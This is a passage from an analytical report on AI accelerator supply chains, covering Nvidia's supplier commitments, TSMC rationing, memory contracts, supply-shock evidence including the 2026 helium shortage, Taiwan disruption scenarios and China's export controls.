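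A large customer can coordinate some of those stages by paying several suppliers to expand at once. Nvidia is funding packaging lines at Amkor and SPIL and buying memory years ahead. It also expects the substrate capacity reserved for it at Kinsus to grow to more than 3.5 times the present level, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). If one of these suppliers is late, the others' new capacity will be partly idle.

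The limiting stage could change again over the next few years. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said that a new N3 fab in Tainan would start volume production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. TrendForce expects the packaging shortage to begin easing slightly by 2027. The memory makers' large new factories mostly open in 2028, so memory could hold back production after wafers and packaging become easier to get. If Patel is right about EUV machines, they would become the limit next, in 2028 or 2029.

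## Accelerator designers and how they secure capacity

A few large accelerator designers have reserved most of the scarce wafers, memory and packaging, often years ahead.

### The main designers and their shares

Nvidia designs GPUs and sells them to cloud companies, AI developers and governments. Its data-centre business earned $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Colette Kress, its finance chief, has also been interim chief executive since November.

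Google designs TPUs for its own services and rents them to companies such as Anthropic. Broadcom and Taiwan's MediaTek help turn Google's designs into finished chips and reserve much of the manufacturing capacity. Broadcom also develops chips with Meta and OpenAI, according to Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia*.

AMD's GPUs compete most directly with Nvidia's. Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Amazon plans to make Trainium more broadly available in late 2027, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026).

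Nvidia's share depends heavily on what is counted.

| Measure | Period | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power shipped | April–June 2026 | 62.5% | 25.4% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Units | 2026 estimate | 49% | 22% | – | – |
| Units | 2027 forecast | 33% | 31% | about 12% | – |
| Revenue of three sellers | Mid-2026 | 78% | 15% (Broadcom) | Not counted | 7% |

The shares of computing power are Epoch AI estimates from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Huawei has another 3.2 percent, which brings the concentration index to about 4,600, equivalent to 2.2 equal-sized firms. Epoch AI calculates computing power by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. This method ignores differences in how much of that speed a customer can use. For most of the estimates,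 the top of the 90 percent range is about twice the bottom, and Amazon's estimates are the least certain.

The 2026 unit shares follow from the growth rates in DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026). The 2027 shares reflect a 1 December revision reported in UDN's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. Nvidia's share of units is lower than its share of computing power partly because many of the other designers' chips are less powerful.

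The revenue row compares Nvidia's data-centre sales of $89 billion in the quarter to July with Broadcom's $16.7 billion from AI chips and AMD's $8.5 billion from data centres. The quarters end at different times, and AMD's figure includes server processors. Google and others pay Broadcom for chips they designed themselves, whereas Nvidia's prices include its profit on the design, so the comparison exaggerates Nvidia's lead. The 86 percent share that Akimitsu reports for one firm in 2025 is closer to this revenue figure than to either of the others.

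### Software, networking and complete racks

Programmers write software for Nvidia's GPUs using its CUDA platform, which includes libraries of routines tuned for each generation of chip. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, has a tool that translates some CUDA code, but AMD acknowledges that the two platforms' tools "are not directly interchangeable". A customer who switches has to convert the code, tune it again for speed and check that it still gives the right answers.

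CUDA matters less to developers who work in PyTorch, a widely used framework that handles most of the communication with the chip. Amazon advertises that PyTorch runs on Trainium "without modification". Making it run fast is harder, however, and a large AI company may need its own engineers to do it. Anna Wu of Floodlines Research told Bloomberg that moving AI work away from Nvidia was slow and costly.

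Nvidia also sells the switches and cables that connect its accelerators, so a customer can buy a complete rack that Nvidia has already tested. Its largest cloud customers put Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware. This advantage is shrinking. AMD's Helios rack connects 72 GPUs, the same number as a Vera Rubin rack, while Amazon links up to 144 Trainium3 chips and Google builds pods of 9,216 TPUs.

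### Buyers' own chips

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the October quarter. At that margin, an accelerator that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. A large buyer can keep part of the difference by designing its own accelerators.

Suppose a custom chip costs the buyer $20,000, including Broadcom's profit, and performs as well as an accelerator that sells for $40,000. If the design and software cost $2 billion, the buyer recovers its investment after 100,000 chips. If it needs only 10,000, development alone adds $200,000 to the cost of each one. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic explains why Google and Amazon develop their own accelerators while smaller companies buy or rent theirs.

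Custom chips suit large, predictable workloads, and GPUs are better for work that changes often. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips should grow by 44.6 percent that year, compared with 16.1 percent for GPUs sold on the open market.

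So far these chips have limited Nvidia's growth more than they have reduced its share. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has supplied at least 58 percent of new computing power in every quarter since the start of 2025. Epoch AI also found that Google held more computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

The largest cloud companies bought 56 percent of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, down from about 69 percent a year earlier. One likely reason is that these companies have their own chips. Another is that Nvidia has helped smaller cloud companies buy its products by guaranteeing some of their obligations. Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its guarantees was $118 billion in October, including $105 billion for a single campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI.

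Most of Nvidia's expected loss of share has yet to happen. DIGITIMES expects Google's shipments to grow by 134 percent in 2027, to more than 8 million chips, and Nvidia's by 11.7 percent. It cut its Nvidia forecast by 500,000 units, from 18.2 percent growth, because of the November export rule and customers' greater use of their own chips. These forecasts are for the number of chips, so a more powerful generation could keep Nvidia's share of computing power well above a third.

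### Four ways to reserve capacity

A designer normally starts by giving the supplier a forecast of what it will need, which the supplier uses to plan production. A forecast commits the designer to little, so a designer that fears a shortage may forecast more than it needs. Suppliers therefore look for firmer commitments.

When a designer prepays, the supplier can spend the money on equipment before delivery. In July 2026 Amkor (2026) announced a $1.5 billion agreement under which Nvidia will prepay to support the expansion of Amkor's American packaging capacity. Prepaying is cheaper for a rich company. A designer that pays $1 billion two years early gives up about $100 million if it could have earned 5 percent a year on the money. The same prepayment costs a start-up $440 million if it raises the money at 20 percent a year.

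A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it takes less. If the price is p, the minimum m and the quantity taken q, then

payment = p × max(q, m)

If a designer commits to 100,000 memory stacks at $800 each and then needs only 60,000, it still owes $80 million, or $1,333 for each stack it uses. The supplier can build a new production line knowing that the designer will bear much of the loss if demand falls.

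Designers also fund suppliers' plants directly. Nvidia has agreements with Amkor and the substrate maker Kinsus, and is investing billions of dollars in packaging at SPIL. Hardwareluxx put Nvidia's agreements with Amkor at almost $3 billion by November, a total that may include the July contract. AMD has announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwanese suppliers, and its partners also include Kinsus.

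### Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Long-term memory contracts account for most of both increases. Some reports give totals above $500 billion because they add data-centre leases, cloud contracts or guarantees.

| Nvidia's financial year | Approximate dates | Commitments due |
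|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | November 2026 – January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 – January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 – January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | From February 2029 | $26 billion |

The $203 billion due in financial 2028 is about what it would cost Nvidia to make everything it plans to sell that year. Its reported sales and its forecast for the current quarter imply revenue of roughly $424 billion in financial 2027. Nvidia forecasts growth of 75 percent, which would raise revenue to about $740 billion. At its forecast gross margin of 72 to 73 percent, the products would cost $200 billion to $208 billion to make. The match is approximate because some of the parts will go into products sold later, but it suggests that Nvidia has already contracted for the supply to support nearly all of the growth it expects.

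In August, forecasts from Nvidia's customers implied that demand would double the following year, but Huang told analysts that supply would support about 70 percent growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 percent in November, partly because of additional capacity. Kress has since told analysts that Nvidia will put "suppliers first" and be more selective about helping customers, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

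If demand falls, these contracts could leave Nvidia with parts it cannot use. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that Huang worried in August about how much memory and wafer capacity Nvidia had promised to buy while its biggest customers were developing alternatives. TrendForce expects several large cloud companies to keep spending heavily in 2027 but is more cautious about 2028, according to UDN's *集邦：明年AI ASIC出貨動能超越 GPU AI伺服器看增三成*. Most of Nvidia's $92 billion in commitments for financial year 2029 falls due in 2028.

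### Shutting out rivals or paying for expansion

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share of the HBM supply rose from about 45 percent at the start of 2024 to over 75 percent at the end of 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, the 3 percent of supply left for companies other than Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon was worth about $340 million. If each accelerator used $3,000 of memory, that would be enough for about 110,000. A start-up with a better design could not have grown much beyond that, regardless of demand.

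Large buyers also pay less. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027, compared with $3.70 to $4.10 for other major customers such as AMD and Google. At the midpoints, the memory for an accelerator with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) would cost Nvidia about $7,300 and a rival about $9,000. SemiAnalysis believes that Nvidia gives SK hynix's parent group preferential access to GPUs in return.

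Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its control of an essential input to keep rivals from getting it. Akimitsu cites Rey and Tirole's work on this. Nvidia doesn't own the memory factories or packaging plants, but a long-term contract for most of their output can have a similar effect.

The counter-argument is that suppliers would have built less without Nvidia's money and guarantees. Whether rivals gain or lose depends on how much of the new capacity would have existed anyway. Suppose suppliers can make parts for 10 million accelerators and Nvidia has reserved 6 million, leaving 4 million for rivals. If Nvidia raises its reservation to 8 million and its contracts lead suppliers to expand capacity to 13 million, rivals get 5 million. If suppliers expand only to 11 million, rivals get 3 million.

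Forecasts suggest that Nvidia's largest rivals will still get capacity. The DIGITIMES figures imply that designers other than Nvidia will ship about 17 million accelerators in 2027, up from 8 million in 2026. SemiAnalysis believes that other customers could use more than 70 percent of TSMC's capacity in 2028.

Google and Amazon account for most of the growth in those totals, so the totals are a poor guide to how small designers are doing. DIGITIMES analyst 姚嘉洋 told a forum in December that Google can reserve Taiwanese wafers, packaging and substrates through Broadcom and MediaTek because it orders so much. He expects even Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to have a harder time. If Nvidia cut its commitments, smaller designers might get a larger share of existing capacity, but suppliers might also expand less.

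### Why TSMC rations its wafers

In early 2026 TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more chips. The company allocates production based on annual forecasts, according to a report by The Information cited in Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. According to Chen, Nvidia and Apple still had the largest allocations of advanced capacity in September, while Amazon had gained N3 wafers after sending TSMC more finished designs.

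TSMC could charge much more for its wafers. Epoch AI puts the price of an N3 wafer at about $20,000. If a wafer yields enough dies for 22 large accelerators that sell for $40,000 each, those accelerators bring in $880,000. Doubling the wafer price would add only about $900 to the cost of each accelerator, and a designer with no other source would probably pay it.

One reason for TSMC to limit price increases is that angry customers might help build up a competitor. Suppose TSMC doubled the price for two years, and some customers then left for ten. The increase would bring in an extra $40,000 for each wafer of annual output. For each wafer of annual output that later moved elsewhere, TSMC would lose about $133,000 in profit over the ten years, if N3 earns the company's average gross margin of 66.4 percent. TSMC would be worse off if more than 30 percent of its volume left. If it could not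 cut the costs of its idle lines at all, the threshold would be 20 percent.

Losses that large seem unlikely in the next few years because Samsung and Intel are still struggling, so the threat of rivals is probably not the whole explanation. TSMC also remembers the fall in demand after the pandemic boom, which left manufacturing lines idle. This year's highest bidder may be unable to afford wafers in three years, while phone makers have bought steadily for more than a decade. Selling everything to the highest bidder could also leave TSMC dependent on one or two AI companies. TSMC does raise prices, but gradually enough that its customers can plan for the increases.

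### Price limits in memory contracts

Memory makers have let prices rise much further than TSMC has. To protect themselves from sudden changes, buyers and sellers sign long-term agreements with a ceiling and a floor around an agreed price, as 헤럴드경제 explains. The buyer pays the market price while it stays between the limits:

contract price = min(ceiling, max(floor, market price))

Suppose the agreed price is $100, the floor $80 and the ceiling $130.

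| Market price | Contract price | Who gains from the contract |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | $80 | Seller, by $20 |
| $110 | $110 | Neither |
| $450 | $130 | Buyer, by $320 |

The contract also has to fix quantities, because the seller would rather deliver to someone else when the market price is $450, and the buyer would rather buy elsewhere when it is $60.

SK hynix signed such agreements earlier in the boom than its competitors, so its price ceilings were below the market price when ordinary DRAM became expensive. Its share of DRAM revenue fell from 39 to 26 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint's Hwang Min-seong attributes the drop partly to the contracts and partly to falling HBM prices, which affected SK hynix more than its rivals. Buyers who sign now have less to gain, because sellers will set the limits around today's high prices.

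### Successive monopolies

An accelerator passes through several firms with market power, and each adds its own profit margin. Akimitsu cites the economist Spengler's 1950 result that a chain of monopolies produces less and charges more than a single monopoly would.

Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity, and production costs nothing. A monopolist's profit is Q(100 − Q), which is highest at Q = 50, so it charges 50 and earns 2,500.

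Now split the work between a foundry, which charges w per chip, and a designer, which sells to the public. The designer earns (100 − Q − w)Q and does best by selling

Q = (100 − w) / 2

The foundry knows this and sets its price w to maximise w(100 − w)/2, which gives a price of 50. The designer then sells 25 chips at 75 each. The foundry earns 1,250 and the designer 625, for a total of 1,875, which is less than the single monopolist earned. Customers also pay 50% more per chip and buy half as many. With a third monopolist in the chain, output would halve again to 12.5 and the price would rise to 87.5.

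The model also predicts that margins fall along the chain, whereas actual gross margins rise. In the model, with three firms and no costs, the first firm keeps its whole price, the second 33 percent of its price and the third 14 percent.

| Company | Position | Gross margin | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Makes the EUV machines | about 53% | 2025 |
| TSMC | Makes and packages the dies | 66.4% | Third quarter of 2026 |
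| Nvidia | Designs and sells the accelerators | 74.8% | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |

Gross margins are an imperfect test, because they leave out research spending and real firms have production costs. But the order makes sense if suppliers charge less than they could. When TSMC sells a scarce wafer for $20,000, much of the profit from the scarcity goes to whoever sells the finished accelerator.

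Another reason EUV machines fit the model badly is that the foundry buys each machine once and does not pay ASML per wafer. If a $270 million machine supports 50,000 wafers a year for five years, it adds about $1,080 to the cost of each wafer, or 5 percent of the price of an N3 wafer. Even a large increase in ASML's prices would barely change the cost of an accelerator.

Contracts can remove the problem between a foundry and a designer. In the two-firm example, the foundry could supply chips at its cost of zero in return for a fixed payment. The designer would then sell 50 chips and earn 2,500 before the payment. Any payment between 1,250 and 1,875 would leave both firms better off than under separate pricing. Prepayments and take-or-pay contracts work partly this way, because once a designer has committed to paying for a quantity, it gains nothing by selling less to keep prices up.

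Fixed capacity weakens the prediction further. Suppose the foundry can make only 20 chips. A single monopolist would sell all 20 at 80. With two firms, the designer would still sell all 20 at 80 as long as the foundry charged no more than 60, so the extra margin would not affect customers. It would only determine how the two firms split the profit of 1,600. The foundry would get 1,200 at a wafer price of 60 and 200 at a price of 10.

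The model would become more relevant if supply caught up with demand. If the foundry doubled its capacity to 40 chips, a single monopolist would use all of it, but two firms that each set their own price would sell only 25 chips and leave the rest idle.

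## What happens when a stage is interrupted

A supply contract is little help when the supplier cannot produce, because most contracts include a force majeure clause, which excuses missed deliveries caused by events outside the supplier's control. Economists have measured customers' losses from such failures by studying natural disasters, which strike suppliers for reasons unrelated to their business.

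### Evidence from natural disasters

In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016) followed listed American companies from 1978 to 2013. These companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, which shows who supplies whom. When a major disaster struck the county where a supplier had its headquarters, Barrot and Sauvagnat compared the change in its customers' sales growth with the change at companies whose suppliers had escaped.

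Customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of 10 percent, even though the suppliers in the sample account for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs. Customers did not recover the lost sales later. Each dollar of sales lost at a supplier led to $2.40 of lost sales at its customers.

The damage depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Barrot and Sauvagnat call a supplier "specific" if it sells differentiated goods, spends heavily on research or obtains many patents. Disasters at specific suppliers cut customers' growth by 3.2 to 5.0 percentage points, while those at other suppliers mostly had no detectable effect. After a disaster at a specific supplier, the customer's undamaged suppliers lost sales too. Similarly, HBM makers would lose accelerator orders if packaging stopped.

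Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied the Japanese earthquake of March 2011 using data on about half of all Japanese companies. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output, but the damage spread well beyond them.

| Companies outside the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers of stricken companies | 3.8 |
| Suppliers of stricken companies | 3.1 |
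| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

Carvalho and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points the following year. Without trading links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss would have been 0.21 points.

Customers with more choice of suppliers suffer less from disruptions. *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks* (Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo, 2022) found that American companies buying from many suppliers, places or producers passed on less of the damage. All three studies report averages across ordinary companies, whose suppliers mostly recovered within a year. They support the idea that irreplaceable inputs are dangerous, but their percentages can't be scaled up to estimate the effect of losing a monopolist completely.

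### Six interruptions from 2019 to 2025

Chipmakers have narrowly avoided major losses several times. The prices and shares in the table are approximate, and "none reported" does not rule out small losses that companies did not disclose.

| Episode | Supply at risk | Output lost | Price change | Main cushions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese export controls on South Korea, 2019 | Over 90% of South Korea's imported photoresist | No chip output reported | No lasting jump | Stocks, licences, other sources |
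| War in Ukraine, 2022 | About half of the world's chip-grade neon | No chip output reported | Rose many times over | Stocks, Chinese neon, recycling |
| Chinese controls on gallium and germanium, from 2023 | 99% of gallium, about 60% of germanium | No major chip stoppage reported | Roughly doubled outside China by the end of 2024 | Stocks, third countries, recycling |
| Hualien earthquake, April 2024 | Most leading-edge chips | Some wafers scrapped | No lasting change | Sturdy buildings, fast repair |
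| Flooding at Spruce Pine, September 2024 | 70–90% of ultra-pure quartz | About two weeks of mining | No lasting jump | Stocks at later stages |
| Nexperia dispute, October 2025 | Basic chips for cars | Car production, chiefly at Honda | Spot prices jumped | Exemptions from the export ban |

In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for three materials sold to South Korea: photoresist, hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning, and a polymer for displays. Its recorded exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero that August. Samsung and SK hynix kept their factories running on existing stocks, and Japan approved some photoresist shipments within weeks. Korean companies also improved their own hydrogen fluoride. By 2020, South Korea's purchases of the chemical from Japan were more than 80 percent below their 2018 level, so Japanese suppliers suffered a more lasting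 loss than the chipmakers.

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of DUV lithography machines. Two Ukrainian companies that purified it stopped work after Russia invaded in 2022. Chipmakers were prepared because they had learned to hold more gas and use less of it after an earlier price spike in 2014. Chinese producers also increased their output. A longer shortage would have stopped DUV machines first, since EUV machines make their light from tin, but advanced wafers need both kinds of machine.

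China's controls on gallium and germanium took effect in August 2023, and exports of both metals stopped for a time while companies waited for licences. In December 2024 China banned sales to the United States, then suspended the ban in November 2025. American buyers got some of the metal through third countries. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on both would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 percent of its annual output. These restrictions tested the accelerator supply chain only mildly, because accelerators' processor dies are made of silicon and buyers never lost gallium completely.

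The Hualien earthquake was Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70 percent of its tools working again within 10 hours and reported no damage to its EUV machines. It estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance, or 0.4 percent of that quarter's revenue. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost more, about NT$5.3 billion, because it struck closer to the company's large fabs in Tainan.

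At Spruce Pine, the floods did more damage to roads and power lines than to the quartz mines, and production began to resume about two weeks later. Crucible and wafer makers had enough stock to last through the interruption.

The Nexperia dispute had a worse outcome. The Dutch government took control of the chipmaker from its Chinese owner, and China then blocked exports from the Chinese plant that packages most of its chips. Many of these chips cost only a few cents, but carmakers had not qualified enough substitutes. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada.

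### The helium shortage of 2026

The largest test so far began at the end of February 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz and Qatar stopped producing helium. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported in March that Qatar had produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, and that chip factories were "weeks away from feeling it". Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, carry reactive gases into deposition tools and find leaks in vacuum chambers.

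Taiwan looked especially exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). The American supplier Airgas declared force majeure in March. It offered one customer at most half its usual helium, with a surcharge (Hindustan Times, *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*).

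Chip production continued through the helium disruption caused by the Iran war. After ten weeks, Hutcheson's *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (2026) found no measurable effect on the industry's sales or output. In October, helium spot prices were three times their pre-war level, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemist who had heard of no plant closures. By then, Samsung's and SK hynix's memory lines were running nonstop, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

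Helium stocks covered the first months of the war. The helium market had been in surplus beforehand, according to Scientific American. TSMC's finance chief told investors in April that the company had safety stock and suppliers in several regions (Business Recorder, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). South Korea had enough helium until at least June, and its companies were paying premiums for more, mostly from the United States (Axios, *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies*, 2026).

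Recycling made those stocks last longer. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, so it has to buy only the other 10 to 20 percent. At that rate, a reserve that would last four weeks without recycling lasts 20 to 40 weeks, if the factory can store it as compressed gas, because liquid helium would boil away sooner.

By July, the United States had become the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026), in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*. American helium exports had risen 70 percent by October. But China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, interprets as a sign that Beijing expected a long disruption.

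Chipmakers were probably protected most by their ability to outbid other helium buyers. Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* cites a Moody's analyst who says the chip industry uses about a quarter of all helium, while CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* puts its share at a fifth. If chipmakers kept their full supply and nobody drew on stocks or raised output elsewhere, all other users would have to cut their consumption by 41 to 44 percent. A University of Chicago laboratory faced a similar cut when its supplier limited it to half of the previous year's amount.

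Chipmakers could afford to pay because helium is a tiny part of their costs. The American foundry GlobalFoundries expected the disruption to cut its margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. If that reflects a doubling of its helium price, helium would have cost it about 0.5 percent of revenue before the war.

The helium shortage continues. Qatar expects its gas plant to take at least three years to return to full operation, and some suppliers are drawing on helium stored in underground salt caverns. The newest large cavern, in Texas, holds up to 3 billion cubic feet (85 million cubic metres). If it was full when the war began, it could replace Qatar's output for about 16 months. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a small American chipmaker, has already restricted deliveries. A longer shortage will probably affect small chipmakers before TSMC,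 because they have less money and fewer contracts.

### Stages with no second supplier

Chipmakers avoided most of the feared stoppages because they held stocks, recycled materials, found other sources or had suppliers that recovered quickly. These protections are weaker when one company makes nearly all of the supply. The helium shock removed a third of world supply, so chipmakers could still bid for the rest. If TSMC's packaging plants stopped, they would find very little comparable capacity elsewhere.

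The effect of an interruption also depends on who else uses the input. Accelerator designers can outbid phone makers for N3 wafers, just as chipmakers outbid laboratories for helium, but few others use CoWoS packaging, so there is little capacity to bid away from them.

| Stage | What would cushion the loss | First effect on accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines (ASML) | Installed machines keep printing | Slower growth, then breakdowns as spare parts run out |
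| EUV mask inspection (Lasertec) | Existing tools, slower methods | Delays to new designs |
| Insulating film (Ajinomoto) | Stocks at substrate makers | Substrate production stops when stocks run out |
| CoWoS packaging (TSMC) | Packages already in testing, small outside packagers | Shipments collapse within about two months |

A sole supplier with several plants is safer than one with a single plant, at least from fires. TSMC has fabs in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, and no ordinary accident would close all three.

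Repairs can take much longer than they did after the Hualien earthquake. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas. The plant needed more than a month to return to normal, and Samsung said about 71,000 wafers were affected. The next month, a fire at Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips, damaged a small part of one fab, but the company took about 100 days to restore full output. Customers struggled to replace either plant's products, and the two shutdowns worsened that year's car chip shortage.

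The lost output depends heavily on the wafers inside the fab when it stops. An accelerator wafer starts 18 to 23 weeks before shipment and leaves the foundry about 10 weeks before shipment, so a fab holds 8 to 13 weeks of unfinished production. If the plant stops for d weeks and has to scrap a share s of wafers in process, the loss measured in weeks of normal output is

lost output = d + s × (L − 10)

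where L is the number of weeks from wafer start to shipment. A four-week stop costs four weeks of output if every wafer survives. If all are ruined, it costs 12 to 17 weeks. TSMC's quick recovery in 2024 therefore saved more than the days of production themselves, because long interruptions can spoil wafers that are waiting between steps.

### Estimates for Taiwan

An earthquake or accident might stop part of TSMC's production, while a blockade or war could stop all of it, along with the work of the Taiwanese companies that test accelerators, make substrates and assemble servers. The best-known estimates of the cost measure different things.

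| Estimate | Scenario | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwanese foundries produce nothing for a year | $490 billion in lost revenue for electronics makers |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | A blockade halts Taiwan's trade with the world | Over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A blockade | About 5% of world output in the first year |
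| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A war that draws in the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |

The first estimate covers only the effect of missing chips. Rhodium calls its figure conservative because it leaves out sanctions and military responses. Bloomberg's war scenario adds a financial shock and a breakdown in trade between China and the West. A large part of its total would arise even if Taiwan made no chips.

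These estimates all predate most of the AI boom. By October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre sales alone were running at about $430 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole loss the 2021 study expected for electronics makers, so repeating the calculation today would give a much larger number.

### How soon accelerator shipments would fall

Epoch AI's figures for production lags let us trace a stoppage week by week. Packaging happens about 8 weeks before an accelerator ships. The table relies on a guess that companies outside Taiwan hold finished accelerators equal to four weeks of shipments, but this matters only in a blockade.

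| Weeks after the stop | TSMC's fabs stop, packaging continues | TSMC's fabs and packaging stop, ports stay open | Nothing leaves Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Normal | Normal, from packages already in testing | Stocks abroad only |
| 5–8 | Normal | Normal, then the last packages ship | Close to zero |
| 9–10 | Normal, from the last finished dies | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| 11 onwards | Close to zero, apart from stored dies | Close to zero | Close to zero |

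The lags are central estimates, so the real decline would be more gradual. It would reach data centres a few weeks later, because server makers first have to build the accelerators into racks. Designers would ration the remaining supply and might hold some back for their best customers or for repairs.

TSMC reported 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, up a week from the previous quarter because of the new N2 process. This is a smaller cushion than it sounds, because much of the inventory is probably unfinished wafers. A stopped fab could not finish them, and a blockade would trap them in Taiwan.

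Even undamaged fabs could not keep running through a long blockade. Taiwan generates nearly half of its electricity from imported gas and normally holds less than two weeks' supply. The government could give fabs priority for electricity over homes and other factories, but the fabs would still need photoresist from Japan and spare parts from abroad.

Plants elsewhere would replace little of the lost output in the first year. TSMC's Arizona fab could keep making Blackwell dies, but it has no packaging plant beside it. Samsung and Intel could supply wafers and some packaging, but only to designers who had already adapted their chips to those companies' processes, and almost no accelerator designer has done so.

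Replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and cost $350 billion or more, according to the 2021 study. If TSMC has half of the 250 to 300 EUV machines that Patel estimates are installed, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about a year and a half or longer, at the rate planned for 2027. Without the engineers who run the Taiwanese fabs, reaching good yields would probably take longer than installing the machines.

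Accelerators already in data centres would keep running during an interruption. Suppose the industry planned to double its installed computing power in a year, but no new accelerators arrive and 5 percent of the old ones fail. Capacity would end the year 5 percent below where it started and at about half the planned level. AI companies could still serve customers and train models on their existing accelerators, but they would have to choose between the two more often, and the price of renting an accelerator would rise sharply.

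## China's attempt to replace the restricted stages

Fires, earthquakes and trade disputes have interrupted chip supplies for weeks or months, but China has gone without EUV machines since 2019 and without legal imports of advanced HBM since the end of 2024. Its industry therefore shows how far a determined buyer can replace a chokepoint when it has years to try.

### Controls since 2019

| Date | Measure |
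|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, under American pressure, blocks ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts tools and technical help for advanced Chinese fabs |
| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for newer immersion DUV machines, and adds two older models a year later |
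| December 2024 | The United States restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools |

Washington also put individual companies on the Entity List, including the foundry SMIC in 2020 and the memory maker YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

Chinese chipmakers responded to the loss of EUV by buying DUV machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 DUV machines are running in Chinese fabs.

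US rules bar American toolmakers such as Lam Research from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs, but Dutch and Japanese rules still allow ASML and Tokyo Electron to do so, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*.

### The MATCH Act

A bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close that gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It would also stop plants owned by five named companies (SMIC, Huawei, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong) from getting tools, spare parts or repairs without a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

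The bill gives allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules, with a possible extension of 90 days. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to foreign machines. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August with the extension.

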